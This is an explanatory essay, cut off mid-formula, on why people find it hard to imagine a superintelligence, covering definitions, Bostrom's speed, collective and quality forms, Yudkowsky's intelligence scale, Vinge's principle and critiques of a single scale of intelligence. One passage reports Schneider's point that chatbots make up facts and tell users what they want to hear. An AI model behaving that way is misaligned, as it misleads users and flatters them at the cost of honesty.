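# Why people find it hard to grasp a system far beyond the best human in every domain

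## What "far beyond the best human in every domain" means

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive domain, from mathematics and strategy to conversation and persuasion. The idea is about sixty years old. Several leading AI companies now name such a system as their goal, and tens of thousands of people have signed a statement against building it under present conditions. Both groups describe it in nearly the same words. Yet a reader may accept the phrase "far beyond the best human in every domain" and still imagine only a very well-read professor. Researchers and philosophers disagree about why this happens, partly because they don't all define superintelligence the same way.

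### The main wordings

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the idea its first well-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one far better than "any man however clever" at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is itself intellectual work, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". Strictly, his argument needs a lead only in machine design, and leads in all the other activities could follow from it. Good expected society to change "in an unimaginable way" and said he was in no position to guess the principles on which later machines would work.

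The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to establish the term "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts wisdom and skill with people among those fields as well as creative work in science. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the definition people now usually quote, describing it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions are based on performance. The earlier paper leaves open whether the intellect is a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it has experiences, so someone who doubts that machines can be conscious can still accept the definition.

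The most widely signed wording is in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The institute is a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technology. The statement's preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement has 71,390 signatures and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

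Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote about systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". The institute's press release for its campaign, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), words the claim more loosely than the statement it announces. The wordings of the claim differ in margin (how far ahead the system is), breadth (in how many domains) and comparison (whom it has to beat).

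| Wording | Margin | Breadth | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "far surpass" | all intellectual activities | any one person, however clever |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "much smarter" | practically every field | the best human brains |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | "far surpass" | capabilities, without a list | all of humanity together |
| Bostrom's book, 2014 | "greatly exceeds" | virtually all domains of interest | "humans", without saying which |
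| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "significantly outperform" | essentially all cognitive tasks | all humans |
| Hardin, press release | none beyond "outperforming" | most cognitive tasks | all humans |

None of the definitions in the table gives a number for the margin. "Far", "much" and "greatly" suggest a large one but don't say how large. "Significantly" may be weaker than it sounds, because statisticians use it for any lead that is too consistent to be luck. A program that beat the world champion in 550 of a thousand games and lost the other 450 would be significantly better in that sense. Reporters tend to enlarge the margin. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which is stronger than the wording the signatories had signed.

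The range of tasks a system must master differs even within one document. A system ahead of everyone on six tasks in ten would meet the press release's definition but fall well short of the statement's. In the same release, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio says that frontier systems could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years. He is describing a much nearer milestone, but a hurried reader will mistake it for superintelligence. Companies also use the term inconsistently. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, but this definition doesn't specify by how much. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, expects AI to contribute more than anyone in "nearly every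 field", "vastly outperforming the best humans", which specifies a large margin but slightly fewer fields. Other executives have begun to use the word for AI that already exists, which Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* calls inaccurate.

The comparison probably does most to shape the reader's picture. Good's "any man however clever" strictly covers everyone, so his machine must beat the best chess player at chess and the best diagnostician at diagnosis, though the phrase brings to mind one brilliant individual. This standard is much the same as Bostrom's "best human brains". Beating humanity as a whole is far harder. Mathematicians divide problems among themselves, check one another's proofs and draw on earlier work, so a system could outdo each of them individually and still lose to the profession. The phrase "all humans" in the campaign's statement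 could mean either standard.

No living person is the best in every domain. The best chess player in the world is not the best mathematician, and neither of them is the best negotiator. A person who was the best in every field at once, including chess, fiction and biology, would be unlike anyone in history. Even that person would not meet the definition, because they would only equal the best human in each field, not far exceed them. People usually picture an unfamiliar mind by thinking of somebody they know or have read about and adding a little, and that method soon fails here.

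### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms: speed, collective and quality. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary and discussion of the chapter on these forms, illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces Bostrom's example of an emulation (a working computer copy of a human brain) that runs ten thousand times as fast as the original. It reads a book in a few seconds, writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and fits four years of thinking into about three and a half hours. When a friend drops a teacup, the emulation can watch it fall towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers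 and take a nap. Several hours is a slight exaggeration, since a fall of one metre lasts just under half a second, which would stretch to about an hour and a quarter, but the general picture holds. People who take such speeds seriously point to hardware, and *Superintelligence 5* describes the components of a digital mind as ten million times faster than neurons. We can't infer the speed of thinking from that figure, because a machine might need many more steps than a brain does for one thought.

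A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, give Bostrom's condition that the whole must vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. No existing company or scientific community can meet this condition, because each is itself a current system. In 1998 Bostrom had excluded them for different reasons. They are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His book illustrates collective superintelligence with MegaEarth, a planet with about a million times our population. If one person in every ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time.

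It is less clear what 700,000 Einsteins would get done. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* objects that Europe in 1700 had Newton with fewer than 200 million people, and that the world now has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as in the eighteenth century but far fewer than a thousand Mozarts. He thinks the limit is organisation, because people in a field can read and absorb only so much of what their colleagues produce. Others reply that earlier generations took the easy discoveries. None of them has the data to settle the question. The summary itself gives a smaller case that is easier to check, in which a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one.

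A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans do, at human speed or faster. Bostrom explains this by analogy with amusia. People born with it cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, though they manage most other things normally. At a concert they hear the sounds but miss the melody. Bostrom imagines that all humans similarly lack some talent, and that a machine has it. He also compares humans with other animals, and the argument about human-sized scales relies heavily on that comparison. In *Superintelligence 5*, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that are out of human reach in practice "without necessarily being better or faster at the things humans can do". Such a system would be far beyond people in some domains but might only match them in others, and it would not count as a superintelligence under the stricter definitions above.

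Speed is the easiest of these to imagine because the mind stays familiar and only one number changes. Readers know the thesis, the book and the nap from their own lives. MegaEarth is harder, since one has to guess how a society a million times larger would run itself, but it still contains only people. Quality gives readers nothing familiar to start from. *Superintelligence 5* points out that it is not obvious what multiplying somebody's insight by ten would mean, and Bostrom admits that nobody has any experience of minds above the top of the present human range.

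In principle, differences in quality come down to speed, because a person with pencil, paper and endless time could work through any computation that a machine can perform. But this does little to help people imagine a mind of higher quality, since the person would be following steps without understanding what they accomplished, and could need far longer than a lifetime. Someone who pictures the fast emulation is picturing a human being with a great deal of time, which is already strange but may be the smaller part of what Bostrom had in mind.

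### Where systems stand in late 2026

Superintelligence remains hypothetical, with no generally agreed technical threshold for its arrival, according to Outlook India. Present systems are ahead of nearly all people in some fields, but plainly not in every domain. Wang dates the start of this lead to December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for gifted school pupils. Raj reports that on 21 November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Mathematicians are still checking the proof. Outlook India gives a more modest account, in which an unreleased version of Claude raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2% and the hypothesis remains open. The *International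 AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited by Outlook India, found that general-purpose systems still make basic errors in projects with many steps and still generate false information. No AI system has yet developed its own successor without people. Wang attributes the remaining gaps to know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation, and thinks that intelligence is no longer the obstacle. He may be right, but he is an executive describing what his own company is trying to build.

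Forecasts have moved closer as well. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that some experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. That date is at the early end of the range of opinion, while a survey's headline figure is usually the median, the middle forecast when all are ordered by date. A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, and much of the argument over forecasts is about how well a high score predicts performance in ordinary work.

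### Four explanations

There are four competing views on why the claim is so hard to grasp. The first is that people judge intelligence on a scale where the distance from the least to the most intelligent person takes up almost the whole range, so "beyond the best" sounds like one small step up. Critics of this view argue that no single scale of intelligence exists, and that a listener who cannot picture a system far along it has noticed a real gap in the concept. Other sceptics accept comparisons of abilities but doubt that there is much room above the best humans, at least in the domains that matter. A fourth group attributes the difficulty to ordinary limits of judgement, which also distort people's estimates of many things besides machines.

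If the problem lies in the ruler or in ordinary judgement, the listener has failed to imagine something that could well be built. But if there is no scale, or little room at the top of it, the listener's doubt is reasoned, and a more vivid picture would only mislead. Some of this can be tested. Chess and Go show how much room there was above the best human in two domains where machines have long surpassed people. Scores across many benchmarks help show whether abilities rise together, as the idea of a single scale suggests. Old forecasts can show whether people have expected too little. Survey experiments address the puzzle most directly, by asking people about machines that are better at everything and examining what they seem to have pictured.

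## The view that people measure minds on a human-sized scale

The best-known explanation of why superintelligence is hard to grasp comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In his lectures he used to draw a horizontal line with the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right, the range of intelligence that people meet in everyday life. He calls this line "parochial" in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He then drew the line he thinks we need for talking about machines, which starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein side by side a little further along, and continues far to the right.

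Distances on the longer line represent differences in brain design. Einstein and a dull person both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky expects any genetic differences between them to amount to small adjustments to the same design. A chimpanzee's brain differs from theirs much more than theirs differ from each other, and he adds that a chimpanzee could not tell the two people apart.

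On this view, people deal socially only with other people, so they measure intelligence on a scale that runs from the dullest human they know of to the cleverest. On that scale, a machine as clever as Einstein is already near the top, so a cleverer machine can be only slightly cleverer. People also imagine that progress along the scale is steady, so they expect a machine to take years to get from an ordinary person's level to a genius's. If the human range is only a small part of a much longer scale, both expectations are wrong.

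Bostrom made the same case in his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He said AI would take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee's and more again to reach the village idiot's, but would pass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later". The psychiatrist Scott Alexander illustrates the idea with hypothetical dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. Someone who sees AI reach a mouse's level in 2020, a chimpanzee's in 2030 and an ordinary person's in 2040 will naturally expect it to reach Einstein's in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, it could reach Einstein's level on 2 January 2040, a day after the ordinary person's.

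The evidence that people think with the short scale is mostly anecdotal. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at Yudkowsky's diagram and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky also reports the researcher Carl Shulman's observation that some academics who discuss enhanced humans seem to place a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot, an average human, a professor, a "transhuman" and Einstein at even intervals. That scale ranks the transhuman, who is by definition more than human, below Einstein. In *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky describes a wider habit of talking about Einstein and Newton as if they had magical powers, which treats human minds as if they were already more than human.

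The word "intelligence" may add to the trouble. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, distinguishes the intelligence that all humans share from what psychologists call *g*, a statistical factor that reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. *g* describes differences among people, which Yudkowsky compares to differences of a few millimetres in height among giants. Someone who hears "more intelligent" and thinks of *g* pictures a professor with a high IQ, or a program that is very good at chess and algebra. They leave out persuasion, long-term planning and handling other people, which brains also do. They may then think that intelligence is no match for a gun, even though people used their intelligence to invent guns.

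### Physical reasons for room above humans

Extending the scale of intelligence far beyond humans is only worthwhile if minds that capable could exist. Most of the reasons to think they could come from comparing brains with computer hardware.

Bostrom says in his talk that a neuron fires about 200 times a second, while a transistor performs a billion or more operations in that time. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 100 metres a second at most, while signals in a computer can approach the speed of light. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, uses a figure of 75 metres a second in *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of his online book on the site Intelligence Explosion, and calculates that computer signals can travel about four million times faster. He also points out that slow neurons limit how many steps a brain can take in sequence. At 200 firings a second, a thought that lasts half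 a second can include only about a hundred sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing many things at once, but some computations can't be split up that way, and a machine could run many computations at once while also completing long sequences quickly.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, turn these speeds into an estimate in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fast neuron spikes a hundred times a second, so a transistor that switches a billion times a second switches ten million times between two spikes. If it took a thousand of those switches to do the work of one spike, a machine could still think ten thousand times faster than a person. In the book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they caution that the comparison does not predict how many operations a spike would really take. If the work of one spike took ten million switches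 in a row, the machine would have no speed advantage.

Brains also have to fit inside heads. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) explains that the human birth canal can only widen so far before it makes walking difficult, and that this has held back the evolution of larger brains. A computer can fill a warehouse, and giving an AI ten times as much computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI concedes that present hardware uses far more energy than a brain for the same work. Size alone can't explain intelligence either, since elephants have larger brains than people.

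Supporters of this view also point to how humans evolved. Bostrom says that if the Earth were one year old, our species would have existed for ten minutes and the industrial era would have begun two seconds ago. Evolution has therefore had almost no time to adapt us to science or engineering, and it was never selecting for those anyway. Yudkowsky thinks human brains are adapted to hunting and to arguing over shares of the meat, and he compares Einstein doing physics with such a brain to someone building the fastest car ever made of jelly. Multiplying two three-digit numbers in the head takes most people's full concentration, even with trillions of connections between neurons active. In a passage from his 2014 book, reproduced in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization".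 He reasons that the first species capable of building a civilisation did so as soon as it could, before evolution produced a better one.

These reasons vary in strength, but they all make it unlikely that the best human brain is at a natural limit. As Bostrom wrote in a 2009 answer for Edge, human brain power is not a constant of nature like the speed of light.

### Anthropomorphism and the novelist's problem

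A person can accept all this and still picture something human. Yudkowsky attributes this to anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting humanlike properties in things that aren't human. The only powerful intelligences our ancestors met were other people, whom they could predict quite well by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because human brains are alike. The same method still produces an answer when people apply it to a machine, but nothing warns them that the answer is worthless.

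Yudkowsky's best evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil published in 1996. Their subjects firmly stated that God can be in several places and attend to several events at once. They then heard stories about God, such as one in which God saves people from drowning, and either retold the stories or answered questions about them. Their responses implied a God who was in one place at a time and dealt with one task after another. Another group heard the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors and effectors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. This group also described Uncomp in humanlike terms, though significantly less so than the first group described God.

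The experiment matches the puzzle well, because the subjects sincerely accepted a statement about a mind and then imagined a mind that didn't fit it. But it tested ideas about location and attention, so we can't be sure that people underestimate a machine's intelligence in the same way. Part of the effect may also come from retelling a story, which requires putting one event after another.

An example from *My Childhood Role Model* bears more closely on cleverness. Yudkowsky wanted to show how much a superintelligence could learn from very little evidence. He thought that if he described one in a box, looking through a webcam, readers would ask how it could know what a flat picture means when nobody had told it. The same readers, given a grid of dots and plenty of time, might work out a good deal about where it came from, but they don't credit the machine with even that much ingenuity. So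 he wrote instead about a civilisation with thousands of Einsteins who think for decades. This combines Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence, and readers can imagine it because it consists of people.

Fiction doesn't help much, because authors have the same difficulty. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To show how a much cleverer character solves a problem, the author has to find the solution. A writer can partly get around this by spending a week on a remark that the character makes at once, or by inventing a mystery backwards from its answer, which is how fictional detectives seem so brilliant. But every thought on the page is still one that the author could have. Muehlhauser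 thinks this difficulty and anthropomorphism are the two reasons why the AIs in films are usually about as intelligent as people.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Vinge's difficulty applies outside fiction too. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers, who were much weaker players than Deep Blue, couldn't do this.

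Yudkowsky argues that we can know some things about a mind cleverer than ours. In *Belief in Intelligence* he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows where the friend wants to go and trusts the friend to know the way. Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for this state of mind, in which someone is less sure of what an intelligent system will do and more sure of how things will end.

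Suppose a novice is playing chess against Deep Blue, which has 20 legal moves. She has no idea which it will choose, so she gives each a probability of 5%. This forecast is well calibrated, since exactly one of the 20 moves will happen. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but she would expect Deep Blue to beat her and RandomBlue to soon start giving its pieces away. If each position had 20 legal moves and only one good one, RandomBlue would pick the good move ten times in a row about once in ten trillion attempts, because 20¹⁰ is roughly 10¹³.

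A surprising move also means something different from each program. Suppose a slightly better player expects the move *x* and thinks *z* very unlikely because it looks bad to her. Deep Blue estimates its chance of winning after each possible move and plays the move with the highest estimate. If it plays *z*, she learns that it rated *z* above *x* and every other move. She had thought well of *x*, so *z* is probably stronger than anything she had seen, and she should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays *z*, its random draw has landed on a move that looked bad and probably is bad, so her prospects have improved. She assigned the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but she draws different conclusions because she knows how each program chooses.

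Vinge's limit has exceptions. In noughts and crosses, any adult can learn perfect play, and no machine can surprise them. One reader of Arbital points out that somebody with pencil, paper and endless time could work out all of Deep Blue's moves. People can also guess some of a stronger player's moves, such as the recapture of a queen. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a formal proof of a similar limit for any system smarter than humans, but claims only that nobody can predict such a system's specific actions "precisely and consistently".

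Someone who can't say how a superintelligence would cure a disease or win a war has run into Vinge's limit, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that there is no way to do it. The novice's confidence in Deep Blue depends on knowing its goal from the rules of chess and its strength from its record. She also knows a good deal about what it can't do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. With a hypothetical system, we have no record and may not know its goals. Vingean uncertainty also presupposes a more intelligent player, so it can't be evidence that such a player could exist.

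### Whether the human range is narrow

Yudkowsky's argument is weakest where he infers similar ability from similar brain design. Two brains may be built almost identically and still differ greatly in what they can do. Bostrom's own talk depends on this. He compares Witten with Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to use about 200 symbols, and says their brains are basically the same, though one is a little larger and perhaps wired a bit differently. He argues that the differences can't be very complicated because only 250,000 generations have passed since their last common ancestor. But if minor changes separate Kanzi from Witten, even smaller changes might separate an ordinary person from Witten and still make an enormous difference to ability.

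Alexander began to doubt the argument when he read work by Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI progress. The human range is the distance on a given task between a beginner and the best human. If that range were tiny, machines should cross it quickly, but Grace found that chess programs took about fifty years to cross it. Alexander looks for an explanation that would let him keep Yudkowsky's scale.

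Grace suggests that harmful mutations make people vary in ability. Each generation brings new ones, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people will vary however hard it is to improve on the basic human design. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but an engineer doesn't learn from this how to make it better. If Grace is right, the gap between a dull person and Einstein is little evidence of how hard it would be to go beyond Einstein. Alexander accepts that mutations cause variation, but he doesn't see why it should look large compared with the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person.

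Alexander also considers whether brains are so specialised for older tasks that they play chess very inefficiently. He compares this to a child who owns a powerful gaming computer but can only run Minecraft on it, and has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Weak chess players would then be using a tiny part of their brain's real power. Yudkowsky says something similar about Einstein and physics, so this explanation suits his view well. It fits driving less well, because driving uses the vision and movement that brains evolved for. When Alexander was writing, self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst and the best human drivers. Perhaps they were far better than people at some parts of driving and far worse at others, and only the average looked human. Alexander finds this plausible too, but thinks it odd that the average should land in the human range so often.

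The remaining possibility is that Hofstadter was right and the human range is wide. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If researchers took five years to build a system that scored 20 and continued at the same pace, they would need another 45 years to match Einstein. They would spend more than 37 of those years getting from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

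Alexander tries to check this against real brains, but the result depends on how he measures. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what one would expect for its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five points against two). He also cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. Chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500, so the men's brains differ by up to 450 cubic centimetres, and the smallest of them is 550 larger than the largest chimpanzee brain. Alexander treats these gaps as about equal, and readily admits that brain size is a poor measure of intelligence.

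A wide range of human intelligence would weaken Yudkowsky's prediction that machines will pass us in a day or a month. It wouldn't weaken his claim that they can pass us, because a scale on which Einstein scores 200 can still include a score of 2,000.

### How far above humans, and how soon

MIRI has a better argument for expecting machines to pass human level quickly, and it doesn't depend on the width of the human range. Computers already write text and code much faster than people, and can hold far more in memory. When an AI matches the best humans at the tasks where it is still behind, it will still have these advantages, so it will be well ahead overall. Vinge made the same point when he was asked whether computers would ever be as smart as humans. He said the best answer was probably "Yes, but only briefly." The argument is convincing, but it doesn't establish when machines will catch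 up on their weakest tasks, or whether they will.

MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample to the idea that AI will stall near human level because it learns from human writing. The program became better at Go than any person after three days of playing, without any human games to learn from. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, though, so the program could learn which moves worked from the results of its games. An AI can't get such quick and certain feedback on a theory of history or a plan for a new hospital.

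The argument offers little evidence about how far the line continues beyond humans. Yudkowsky fills the far right with planet-sized computers and godlike beings from science fiction, which he admits is generalising from fictional evidence. The comparison with apes doesn't settle the question either. Bostrom takes it to show that further small changes to the machinery of thought could have enormous consequences. Alexander adds that if evolution raised intelligence so far in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works, as a hydrogen bomb is. Critics reply that the step from apes to humans can't be repeated, because it made humans able to learn anything that someone can explain to them.

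In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats speed and distance as a separate problem. He thinks the key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking power a system gains when it uses its thinking to design better minds. Suppose the first round of redesign improves a system by 10 points, and each later round brings *r* times the gain of the one before. If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20 points. If *r* is 1.1, the system has gained about 159 points after ten rounds and is still speeding up. Both systems pass human level if they start just below it, but the first levels off soon afterwards. Nobody can work out *r* from the distance between a mouse and Einstein, or from the speed of a transistor.

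## The view that no single scale of intelligence exists

Yudkowsky's line, which runs from a mouse to beyond Einstein, treats intelligence as one quantity that a machine could have more of than any person. The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks there is no such quantity. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he says people usually picture intelligence like loudness, so that a small animal is quiet, a genius is loud, and a superintelligence would be a roar. He then asks how to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has evidence for a correct ranking, although zoologists have found remarkable differences in how animals think. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, but it is far behind us at most other things.

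Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept". If he is right, people cannot picture a system far above humans on a single scale of intelligence because no such scale exists. He expects engineers to build many new kinds of mind instead, just as they built aircraft that fly with propellers and fixed wings, which no animal does. His essay lists 26 possible minds, including one that never forgets anything, even false information, and one so slow that fast minds would not notice it.

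Psychologists do put people on a single scale, though, so one reply to Kelly is to extend that scale upwards. The writer Sarah Constantin put this to the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who defends *g* as a measure of differences among people but calls superintelligence incoherent. Pinker's answer appears in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson from the time of OpenAI's early model GPT-3. Pinker calls *g* a statistical construct and compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines may tend to have good sound systems, but no engineer could use the rating to design a "supervehicle". Recalling strings of digits is a standard part of an IQ test, and a few lines of code from the 1970s could do it far better than any human but could do nothing else. Machine abilities may still rise together as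 human ones do, but only machine test scores can show that.

### The trouble with "human-level"

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give a more careful version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They criticize what they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. On this model, AI starts out narrow, able to do one thing or a few, then reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean roughly human level, and finally superintelligence. The model is compatible with any speed of progress. But anyone who draws an intelligence explosion as a steep curve over time needs a scale like the linear model's for the vertical axis.

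Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that "human-level" is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people revise it whenever a machine meets it. People once considered chess a pinnacle of human intellect, but after computers mastered it, they decided that it required less intelligence than they had thought.

The vagueness comes from combining many abilities into one verdict. Suppose someone lists every type of cognitive task, gives each a weight, scores a system on them and combines the results, perhaps with a penalty for doing very badly at an important task. This "Model X" might give the system an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

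They call the human standard unprincipled because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, so machines could equally be measured against them. People learn languages easily but reason poorly about abstract propositions and can hold very little in working memory. We also could not reach our goals in the deep sea or in interstellar space. A dolphin that judged us by our performance in its environment would be as unfair as a person who called a self-driving car stupid because it could not play chess.

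Other recent papers reach similar conclusions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls the comparison with "humans" ill-defined, because people differ in culture, education and the tools they can use. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes human level as "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) infers that human intelligence is not truly general from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem.

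These criticisms weaken the term "human-level" more than the term "superhuman". Human-level chess could mean playing like a beginner or like a world champion, but a program that beats the champion is better than every human player. The theorem also covers all possible problems, including ones where past experience is no guide. A machine could do poorly on most of those problems and still be better than people at everything people do.

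Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that general intelligence is a single real thing, even in humans. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argues that people are born ready for certain intellectual operations and not for others. Vision, for example, requires very complex processing to work out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room, but it is hard to say what this has in common with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of intelligence would exclude a large part of human thinking and much of what AI researchers have worked on. IQ tests don't settle the matter, because language models now score above the human average on them and hardly anybody takes this as proof of human-level AGI.

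### Savant systems and strange intelligence

The linear model also affects what people expect to see on the way to superintelligence. Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) that they expect the wrong thing. She uses "strict AGI" for a system that behaves like a normal human across cognitive tasks, and "savant system" for one that far exceeds people in some ways but has serious deficits in others. She gives chatbots as an example of savant systems, since they can write a ten-page paper in seconds but also make up facts and tell users what they want to hear.

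Schneider thinks a savant system could become superintelligent without ever being a strict AGI. Engineers will try to repair a chatbot's deficits, but they have no reason to slow its writing to a human pace just to satisfy a definition. By the time they had repaired the last deficit, the system would already be far ahead in everything else. Anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning would never get one. Schneider doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible or that it will come.

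Chilson and Schwitzgebel think intelligence has no well-defined maximum and no fixed point at which a system equals a human overall. On a linear scale, a system on its way to surpassing humans would have to pass such a point, just as every hiker climbing a mountain passes the three-quarter mark, whatever route they take. They use "strange intelligence" for a pattern of strengths and failures unlike that of any human, and "familiar intelligence" for minds that work like ours. Familiarity comes in degrees. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even an octopus has a body and has to find food and a mate. AI has neither a body like ours nor our evolutionary history, and they call it the strangest intelligence people have met so far.

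Image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture, illustrate the view that no single scale of intelligence exists. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person sees any difference, and the program will then give it an absurd label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which counts against some critics' claim that these mistakes proved the programs had understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a machine that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, similar to those that optical illusions reveal in people, whereas the linear model would have to rank the machine far below us. They also say that enthusiasts can't infer broad ability from a high score on one kind of test.

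The view that no single scale exists suggests another reason why superintelligence is hard to picture. Most people imagine the pattern of human abilities they already know, with every ability made stronger. A machine that proves a new theorem and then miscounts the letters in a word doesn't fit that picture, so people are tempted to dismiss either the proof or the mistake.

### The best attempt at one number

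Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already started from almost the same idea and turned it into a single number, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their informal definition is an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula for an agent's score is:

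Υ(π) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ V

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. Both a person and a program qualify.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a job. It answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward when the guess is right.
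- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment μ in a set called E, which contains all those that a computer could in principle simulate and that pay out at most 1 in total.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, from 0 to 1.
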